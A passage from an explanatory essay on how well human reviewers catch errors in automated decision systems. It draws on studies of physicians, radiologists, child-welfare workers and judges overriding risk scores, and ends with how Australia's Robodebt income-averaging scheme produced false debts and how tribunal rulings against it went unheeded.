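Doctors also rejected more than half of an AI system's wrong answers in a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, but few realised that the system was failing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, but set it to be right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

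Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing because it makes people think about the case before the AI can influence them. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help physicians recognise and override wrong answers.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where flipping a coin would have scored 50%. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so physicians were correct only when they rejected its answer, which they did 58% of the time. That is far better than Anthropic's testers did, but the physicians would have done better without the AI. The initial answers of physicians who decided before seeing the AI's answer stayed about as accurate throughout the trial, and in the last three blocks they were more accurate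 than the answers physicians gave with the AI's help.

The physicians also made results worse when the AI worked well. Accepting every AI answer in the first block would have scored 90%, but the physicians scored about nine percentage points lower because they rejected advice that was mostly right.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, physicians who decided first ended up with 52% of their answers correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start. An independent judgment only protects against a wrong recommendation if the person sticks to it, and many of these physicians evidently didn't. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did, even though those answers had not become less accurate.

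After the trial, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a change. Physicians could therefore reject individual answers without recognising that the system itself was failing. A physician who does not recognise this may correct a patient's diagnosis but has no reason to report a problem with the system.

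Eighteen of the "48 physicians" were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, which makes the result less alarming, although experience did not change the results. The participants had no patient to examine and no medical history beyond a few basic details. A real system would rarely fall to zero accuracy within 40 cases. A slower or less complete failure might be harder to notice, but it would also leave more time for complaints or other evidence to accumulate.

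### Loss of skill

The physicians in the trial could at least classify heart sounds without help, but relying on accurate AI for a long time may erode that ability. Schlicker and colleagues cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, these doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of the difference, since the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI.

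If the effect is real, review can get worse even while reviewers keep the same training certificates and authority. Deciding first may therefore still be worthwhile. It takes more time and didn't improve accuracy in Schlicker and colleagues' trial, but they think it could preserve diagnostic skill.

### Radiologists and lung scans

The best results for human review come from a study of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, examined 32,501 scans from an 18-month period. The trade magazine RT reports that the AI and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of them. Specialists reviewed the disagreements and sided with the radiologists 88.7% of the time. The radiologists found 483 cases that the AI had missed, or 15% of all confirmed cases. Radiologists working with the AI found 99.2% of the clots.

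This is strong evidence that omission errors aren't inevitable. The radiologists looked for clots in scans that the software had passed as clear, and found them. The 99.2% may be somewhat too high, because the specialists reviewed disagreements between the AI and the radiologist, and a clot that both missed would not have led to a disagreement.

But these radiologists interpreted the scans themselves, as they had before the software arrived, rather than only checking the AI's answers. The equivalent at the benefits agency would be for an officer to work out every claimant's entitlement from the original documents and then compare the result with the software's. That would catch many errors, but it would save little labour, and saving labour is usually the reason to automate.

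This independence may weaken over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a similar tool at another American health system, using 117,063 scans from before and after the tool was introduced. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the findings were usually right, become too deferential, or agreed for fear of liability for a missed clot. Agreement rates alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

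Two details suggest that the radiologists did not simply defer to the AI. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of the AI's alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so the software acted more as a second reader than as a first opinion. Even after five years, some radiologists still rejected about half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. This variation is also a problem, because how much scrutiny a positive result gets depends partly on which radiologist is on duty.

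### Child-welfare workers and the wrong risk scores

The Allegheny County evaluation, which Green acknowledged as an exception to the general failure of oversight, examined how reviewers responded to a real software fault. From August 2016, the county's tool showed child-welfare hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports of possible abuse or neglect. Some scores were wrong, often because the software treated a family's past contact with public services as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the score workers saw with the one the tool should have shown.

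Workers often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Workers relying on the displayed score alone could not have told these reports apart, so they must have used other information, either from the phone call or from the county's records.

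The outcomes suggest that the workers chose well. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same range. This check covers only the reports that workers sent for investigation, so nobody knows how many of the families they turned away also needed help.

Workers were less successful when the score was too high. The tool marked the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. Workers investigated 66% of all marked reports and 57% of those marked wrongly. The need for approval may partly explain why they still investigated most of the wrongly marked reports, since a worker could recognise an inflated score and decide that contesting it wasn't worth the trouble.

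De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several reasons for the workers' success. The workers could still see the correct history in the county's database when the tool had misread it. They had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The study is limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the "correct" score was only a prediction.

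The display showed workers a score but not the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if they had seen those data, but might also have trusted the summary and stopped checking the database. The hotline workers, like the physicians who rejected wrong answers about heart sounds, could correct a case without knowing that the system had a fault.

### What happens on average

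Individual studies can support almost any view of reviewers, so it helps to look at many together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The researchers used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores, so that experiments with different scales can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

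The combination of people and AI beat both when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of several tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of them.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
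|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the birds, people corrected many more of the AI's errors than they introduced. With the hotel reviews, they must have corrected some errors too, but they introduced more. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, this is a problem for organisations that automate because the software is more accurate than their staff, since they rely on the same staff to correct it.

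*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same group, again finds that, on average, people with AI do better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever does better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The first figure draws on 1,955 comparisons and the second on only 171, because few studies also test the AI alone. Results vary widely between studies in both analyses, so neither average predicts how a particular agency's officers will perform.

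There are exceptions with generative AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o did better than the model alone, and attributed this to a skill that combines asking the model for useful information, checking its answers for errors and relying on it to the right degree. However, GPT-4o is far behind current models, and a stronger model leaves fewer errors for people to find.

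Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments understate how well people could do. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned whether the answers were right. Without that feedback, people had little chance to discover when the AI was unreliable.

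Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with worse joint results when people got no feedback (*g* = −0.31) and better results when they did (*g* = 0.30). The second estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero or negative. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them might account for the pattern. It is still plausible that feedback matters, because explanations only help people judge a system if they can find out which ones accompanied wrong answers.

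### When a reviewer adds information

A reviewer who sees only the system's output can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one that looks the same. The reviewer can adjust for a known bias, for instance by ignoring all scores below 12, but the agency could program that adjustment into the software. To do better than such a rule, the reviewer needs evidence that the system lacked or misread. The Allegheny workers had such evidence in the database and the phone calls. A coding agent's user also has it when the question is whether they meant to authorise a deletion.

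*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. The radiologists performed better when they were given contextual information that the AI did not have. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. This is the opposite of automation bias, and a reason not to assume that every reviewer is too trusting. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. But two readers of the same blurred image are likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

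Extra evidence helps only reviewers who can interpret it and have time to look at it. The heart-sound trial suggests that they must also trust their own judgment enough to stick to it. Feedback could build that trust, but many organisations give reviewers very little. A benefits officer who wrongly approves stopping someone's payments may never hear of the mistake if another office handles the appeal. Appeals are also unlikely to reveal overpayments, because recipients have little reason to challenge them.

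Whether an officer notices the payroll fault depends largely on what the agency shows on screen. An officer who sees two identical wage entries can suspect a duplicate and call the supermarket to confirm it. If the screen shows only the doubled total, the officer cannot tell an honest claimant from someone who has hidden a second job, and restoring the payment would be a guess.

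## How discretionary overrides change outcomes as a whole

An officer who has to guess will tend to guess the same way each time. Suppose one officer at the benefits agency restores stopped payments whenever the claimant has children, while another restores almost none in the last week of the month, when the backlog is worst. Nobody wrote these policies down, but they affect who gets paid. Together, the officers' overrides amount to a second decision rule on top of the software's.

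Decisions made with overrides may be better as a whole than the automated decisions alone, as they mostly were when Allegheny County's hotline workers departed from wrong risk scores. They may also be worse, and checking overrides one at a time won't show which, because each can look reasonable. Green borrows the phrase "essential paradox" to describe how officials who deal with the public must apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to each person's circumstances. Agencies often automate to make decisions more consistent, and letting staff override those decisions brings back some of the inconsistency.

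### Comparing overrides with the recommendations they replace

Much of the evidence comes from American courts. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge also receives a recommendation based on that score. Judges can almost always override the recommendation, which is part of why courts have accepted risk scores.

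Comparing the outcomes of judges' actual decisions with what would have happened if they had followed every recommendation measures the combined effect of two kinds of override. Some judges override because they want to release more or fewer people than the algorithm recommends, and others because they think the algorithm is wrong about who is risky. Only overrides of the second kind test the judges' accuracy. Isolating them requires a counterfactual in which the algorithm releases as many people as the judge did.

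Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 80 of 100 defendants, and eight of the 80 would miss court or be rearrested. A judge overrides some of the recommendations and releases only 70, of whom seven miss court or are rearrested. The rate is 10% in both cases. If the judge had released the 70 defendants the algorithm ranked safest, perhaps only five would have done so. The judge detained ten more people and reduced the number who miss court or are rearrested by one, when detaining the ten the algorithm ranked riskiest of the 80 might have reduced it by three.

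The measure of a judge's discretion is therefore:

*effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate among the people the algorithm would have released at the same release rate*

A positive result means that the judge's choices were less accurate than the algorithm's.

The second rate is hard to measure because a defendant in jail can't miss court or commit a crime outside. If the algorithm would have released someone whom the judge detained, nobody knows how that person would have behaved. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse, who never have a loan to repay. Estimating the rate only from defendants whom judges released would bias the result. If judges are good at spotting risk, the low-scoring defendants they release will be safer than the low-scoring defendants they detain, so the algorithm will look better than it is.

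Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees similar defendants. When a lenient judge releases nearly everyone with a low score, the behavior of those defendants shows how the people detained by stricter judges would probably have behaved. If no judge releases everyone, researchers can plot the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extend the line to a release rate of 100%.

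### Bail decisions in a mid-Atlantic city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applies this method to 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in 2025.

The city's tool adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age at first arrest, past convictions and pending charges. It converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A new-arrest score of 6 leads to a recommendation to detain. The tool recommended detention for 16% of defendants and release for the rest, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

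The judge's report also includes information that the tool ignores, including a detailed description of the charges and notes from a pretrial services officer. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which generally lasts less than five minutes. They may override the tool for any reason. They rejected 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall. Because the tool recommended release much more often, overrides to detain still slightly outnumbered overrides to release.

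Angelova and colleagues estimate that discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, at the judges' own release rates. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 90% estimate is more precise than the 69% estimate, which has a margin of error of nearly 28 percentage points either way.

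Among the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone, which implies that the people they detained were less risky on average than those they released. The estimate is uncertain, and the two groups could have been equally risky, but even then the judges' choice of whom to detain would not have lowered the rate. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, so the total number of missed court dates and arrests would still rise.

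These results depend on how the missing outcomes are filled in. If the researchers had ignored the random assignment and assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. When they used the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or the worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges did worse.

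Judges might also have aims that the calculation leaves out. A judge who cares mainly about violence could look inaccurate if the measure gives a missed court date the same weight as an assault. The researchers repeated the analysis counting only violent arrests, and again weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and got similar results. The law also reduces this concern, because these judges were legally allowed to consider only the risk of missing court or being rearrested.

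The comparison is between judges who saw the algorithm's recommendation and the algorithm alone, so it doesn't show that the judges would have decided better without the recommendation. It also counts defendants who could not pay their bail as detained, so some apparent overrides may have come from judges who expected the defendant to pay and be released.

### The judges who did better than the algorithm

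About 10% of the judges improved on the algorithm. They tended to do better on both accuracy and racial fairness, with smaller gaps between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well, so the success of this group was not just luck.

The better judges did not override less often than their colleagues, and they used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree did not predict which judges were better. Only a background in police work did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

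The better and weaker judges seem to differ mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also less willing to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They set money bail more often, whereas the better judges more often required drug treatment, supervision or no contact with a victim.

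The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the person in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed after such cases. Usually a different judge had released the person who was arrested.

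These findings complicate the case for giving reviewers more context. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did better with extra context, but it seems to have made the weaker judges' decisions noisier.

Angelova and colleagues caution that their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how well each judge performs, so a court would have difficulty using them to let only the better judges override. They could describe the better judges as a group because they had thousands of cases and random assignment, neither of which a benefits agency with a dozen officers would have. An agency can more easily teach every officer which facts predict a wrong decision, though the study did not test this training.

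Evidence from other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm ended up with worse hires. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

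### Kentucky and Virginia

Someone has to choose the cutoff at which a risk score should change a judge's decision, and that choice reflects a view of how much risk the public should accept. Kentucky changed its scoring method in March 2011 and again in 2013. Between those changes, the method stayed the same while the law around it changed. Officials scored each defendant from 0 to 24 points and told the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state began recommending release without money bail for everyone below 14 points, which covered 90% of defendants. Before then, judges had released only 32% on those terms.

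If judges had always followed the new recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that it rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, then fell below its starting level within a couple of years. The median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges released more than 70% of these defendants without money bail, while others released almost none that way.

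The recommendation did influence judges, however. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, in about 131,000 Kentucky cases. Decisions to release without money bail rose by about half. This is compatible with the small rise in actual releases, because many defendants had previously gone free by paying bail.

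Kentucky's overrides also widened a racial gap in who avoided money bail. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were about equally likely to avoid it. The recommendation then raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants.

One explanation is that individual judges read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. Megan Stevenson said in The Intercept (2020) that judges treated "moderate" risk as low for white defendants and as a warning for Black defendants. But Albright attributes most of the gap to differences between judges. Judges who handled more Black defendants' cases were less likely to follow the recommendation for any defendant. When Albright's analysis allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically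 significant.

A state can therefore produce unequal results even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Someone reviewing a single judge's cases would find no discrimination, because the gap appears only when the state compares judges.

In 2002, Virginia began using risk scores to identify the quarter of eligible nonviolent offenders least likely to reoffend, and recommended probation or a shorter jail term for them instead of the usual sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges often overrode this recommendation, giving the lighter sentence to fewer than half of these offenders. Use of the scores shifted some punishment from low-risk to high-risk offenders, but neither the overall incarceration rate nor reoffending clearly fell.

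Judges were especially lenient towards young offenders, who tend to have high risk scores. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. The table compares what happened in the two states with what would have happened under full compliance. The Virginia figures are for offenders under 23 and come from a simulation and a comparison with the period before the tool.

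| Outcome | If judges had always complied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky: rise in pretrial release for low- and moderate-risk defendants | 37 points | 4 points |
| Kentucky: how much less likely Black defendants were than white defendants to avoid money bail | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Virginia: rise in young offenders' chance of jail or prison, relative to older offenders | 15 points | 4 points |

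Kentucky's overrides made the racial gap larger than the scores alone would have, whereas Virginia's overrides protected young people from most of the effect of the scores there. Whether Virginia's unwritten rule was an improvement depends on what sentencing is for. The rule failed if the only aim is to keep likely reoffenders locked up, but a sentence also reflects blame, which the tool did not measure. In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young.

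A reform can change outcomes despite overrides. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers compared defendants booked just before and after a court adopted a risk score. Pretrial detention fell, apparently because more poor defendants were released. Violent reoffending did not increase.

Kentucky also ran a programme that automatically released people after low-level arrests, without a judge's decision. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the effect on rearrests was too small to distinguish from zero.

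### How procedure steers overrides

Judges have a career incentive to be harsh. Stevenson and Doleac note that voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but may never notice when a judge jails someone harmless. Most American states elect their trial judges. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints them and two successive governors backed bail reform, jail populations fell sharply after a reform package that included risk scores. The package also made other changes, so the appointments may not explain the drop.

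Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) find in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election become much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions return to normal afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly change. The judges were protecting their jobs, but an agency that saw its override rate fall in those weeks might conclude that they had come to agree with the algorithm.

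A recommendation can also make leniency safer for the judge. Kentucky's judges already had access to the risk levels before June 2011, so the recommendation gave them little new information about a defendant. But if a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could now point to the legislature. Albright tested this idea on people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low risk. Even for them, release without money bail rose by 14 or 15 percentage points from a base of 66%.

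Some judges had not been using the risk levels before the law required it, so part of the overall increase came from the scores. Albright's 2025 revision of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* adjusts for this and estimates the effect of the recommendation alone at 30–40% for defendants near the cutoff. It also cites Hausman (2024) on US immigration detention, where release rates halved after the authorities removed release recommendations from their tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so this is weaker evidence.

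The Kentucky law also required judges to give a reason if they overrode the recommendation, but not if they followed it. Saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough. Some of the increase in leniency may therefore have come from this extra step rather than from political cover, and Albright's comparison can't separate the two. The step was not much of an obstacle, since the median judge still overruled the recommendation often.

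Virginia judges could reject the tool's recommendation of a lighter sentence without explaining why. They must justify in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines, but when the tool recommended a lighter sentence, the guidelines accepted both that sentence and the usual one. From 2009, the legislature formally considered judges' compliance with the guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint them, but a judge could reject every recommendation for a lighter sentence and still be fully compliant.

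Targets can push reviewers towards the machine's answer more strongly than asking them for reasons does. For example, an employee under naviHealth's length-of-stay target may override the projection when a patient's need is obvious, but has a personal incentive to accept it in every doubtful case.

The same thing could happen at the benefits agency if approving a stop took one click and overriding it took ten minutes of writing. An officer with thirty files left would be tempted to approve a stop even after noticing two identical wage entries. The agency would also record reasons for every override but none for approvals, so a careless approval would look the same on file as a careful one.

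Making it harder to disagree can sometimes be justified. In the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges' overrides reduced accuracy, requiring reasons might have prevented more bad overrides than good ones, but in Allegheny County it might have left more families with the wrong decision. An agency that doesn't know how good its officers' overrides are has little basis for discouraging them. It could ask for an equally brief reason whether the officer agrees or disagrees. That would remove the incentive to agree, but it would take time on every file, and officers could soon settle on a stock phrase for each answer.

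## What happens to the rule after a decision is reversed

Written reasons help other claimants only if somebody reads them and can change the software. The same applies to appeals. A claimant at the invented benefits agency may win back a stopped payment while the software goes on adding up duplicate wage reports for everyone else. For the reversal to protect the others, six things have to happen:

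1. The appeals officer records why the decision was wrong. "Two reports of the same wages" is useful to a colleague, but "payment restored" is not.
2. Someone groups the appeal with similar ones and sees that most come from the same supermarket chain.
3. Someone identifies the cause, which is that the software counts both reports when an employer changes payroll provider.
4. Someone tells a manager who has the authority to change the software.
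5. The manager changes it.
6. The agency reopens past decisions, including those of claimants who never appealed.

The steps can happen in a different order, and an agency can skip some of them. A programmer might find the fault without any appeal, or the agency might correct its software for the future and leave past decisions alone. Knowing the cause also doesn't ensure that the agency will fix it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, government lawyers identified the central fault before the scheme began, but it still ran for more than four years.

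### How income averaging created false debts

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated scheme to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits office Centrelink, shared responsibility for it with the Department of Social Services, which handled policy. Kyrou (2024) explains the method in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the totals that employers reported for longer periods, often a year. The software divided the total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who didn't reply, or whose explanation Centrelink rejected, received a debt, usually with a 10% "recovery fee" added.

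Suppose a student earns nothing and claims benefits for the first half of the year, then stops claiming and works full-time at $2,000 a fortnight for the second half. The employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights on benefits | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wages per fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| Wages the software assumes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

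Under a simplified benefit rule, a claimant can earn $300 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The software treats the student as having earned $700 above that limit in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, so it calculates an overpayment of $350 a fortnight. The calculated debt is $4,550, or $5,005 with the fee, although the student declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

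The yearly total is right, but the software creates a false debt by moving wages from fortnights when the student wasn't claiming to fortnights when they were. Averaging would have worked for someone with the same wages all year. According to Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, the department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten claimants had stable fortnightly incomes.

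Before Robodebt, Human Services also matched its records with the tax office's, but officers reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies by hand, often asking the claimant and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, claimants had to disprove the software's figure themselves, sometimes for wages earned five years earlier. Carney reports that the number of debts rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week at the scheme's peak. The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

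### What the departments did with the tribunal's rulings

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace Centrelink's decision with its own. The tribunal's first tier heard social security cases in private, normally without anyone from the department present, and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a new review at the second tier, which usually published its decisions.

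In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal and its predecessors for almost 40 years, set aside a Robodebt at the first tier and ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. Before deciding, Carney invited the department to the hearing and required it to answer specific questions of law. The department did not attend, and in its written reply it left two of the questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful.

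Carney ruled against Robodebt four more times that year, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* recounts. In September, Carney learned by email that the appointment would not be renewed. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later examined the scheme. The former judge Catherine Holmes, who led it, found too little evidence to infer that Carney and others had lost their positions as part of an attempt to prevent scrutiny.

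Other tribunal members reached similar conclusions. The Commission counted 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt because Centrelink had used averaging to calculate it. Some held that averaging was unlawful, while others found only that it had not proved the debt. In another 114 decisions, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. Human Services relied on this disagreement to justify continuing to use averaging. But Holmes found that the 114 decisions, unlike Carney's, had not considered the relevant law. A department faced with conflicting tribunal decisions about the law can also ask a higher body to settle the question.

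The count shows that the tribunal repeatedly completed the first step, recording why a debt was wrong, and that Carney also identified the cause. It runs to 2022, so it probably includes some decisions made after averaging had stopped, and it can't show what share of Robodebts were false because very few people appealed.

Grouping the cases was also difficult because the tribunal did not label Robodebt appeals as such, and the Commission's staff later had to pick them out by hand. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that a manager of the department's appeals branch, who had not read Carney's ruling, told the Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Divided among the staff, that is about 33 decisions each, which looks manageable, although they had other work. At 13,000 a year, the 431 decisions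 would have made up well under 1% of the total, so an employee reading an equal share might have seen none or one.

The Commission found that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions, monitoring the legal principles in them or raising important cases with senior officials. *Learning from merits review* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2024) quotes the Commission's conclusion that such a system "would have been valuable". The head of the department had a legal duty to take relevant tribunal decisions into account, but nobody passed on the adverse rulings.

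Missing information explains only part of what happened. Kyrou says that department lawyers did review first-tier decisions and found no legal error. That finding gave the department good reason to stop averaging, but it complied with each ruling and kept averaging in other cases. In May 2018 someone in the department advised against challenging a ruling because that would bring averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

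The department's in-house lawyers had also advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. According to the Commission's findings in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the pilot should have caused alarm, because its results implied that 60% of planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, Social Services concealed critical information. Another tribunal ruling and a journal article by Carney then led Social Services to consult an outside law firm, which concluded in draft advice in August 2018 that averaging was impermissible. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

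A system for grouping rulings would therefore have made it harder for officials to claim they didn't know about them, but officials who wanted to avoid a public ruling could still have left the method unchanged. This was possible because a claimant who won at the tribunal had no reason to appeal, and if the department didn't appeal either, the case ended in private. The next claimant, and often the next tribunal member, had no way of knowing about it.

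### The Amato case

Court cases eventually helped end the scheme. Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, challenged a Robodebt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was invalid, and the court made orders by consent. That same month, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, *Report*, 2023).

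In Amato, a challenge to one person's debt contributed to a change that protected everyone, which complicates the critics' argument that reviewing one decision leaves the others untouched. The case differed from Carney's rulings in three ways. It was public, so other claimants and their lawyers could use it. It came from a court, so the department could not dismiss it as the opinion of one tribunal member among many. And the government acted on it for every claimant, though the orders concerned only Amato. Case review can govern a whole risk class when all three conditions hold. If the government had quietly conceded, refunded Amato and continued averaging, it would have repeated its response to the tribunal's rulings.

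It is hard to say how much Amato contributed. By November 2019 the scheme had faced almost three years of heavy public criticism, and lawyers were preparing a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of many people. The same case might have had less effect in early 2017.

Reopening past decisions took longer. In 2020 the government settled the class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. In 2025 it agreed to a further settlement, which Carney puts at $548.5 million. These measures reached people who had never appealed, whom separate reversals would not have helped. The judge in the class action concluded that much of the hardship was avoidable. The government could have followed the tribunal's decisions or, if it disagreed, appealed so that a court could settle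 the law.

### A new tribunal and its limits

The Commission recommended that the departments identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish important first-tier decisions. In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal. It must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy or administration. It can compel a department to attend a hearing. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies, and can send important cases to a senior panel whose decisions most other members must take into account.

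The reform also revived the Administrative Review Council, which monitors how government makes and reviews decisions. The council had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, just as Robodebt was starting.

Kyrou, a judge who was president of the old tribunal, believes that with these powers the tribunal would have taken steps to address the scheme by March 2017, when Carney first ruled against it. The president could then have sent the next case of the same kind to the senior panel. The department could still have avoided a ruling by settling that case on the claimant's terms, but Kyrou says the president could then have reported the problem to ministers and asked the Council to investigate. This is plausible for Robodebt, though it depends on a president choosing to act, and on ministers who were relying on the savings.

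Carney accepts that departments can no longer hide adverse rulings in the same way, but argues that the tribunal will notice a systemic fault only if enough people appeal. About one in 2,000 Robodebts reached the tribunal. Carney considers appeals far too weak a remedy for faults that affect so many people.

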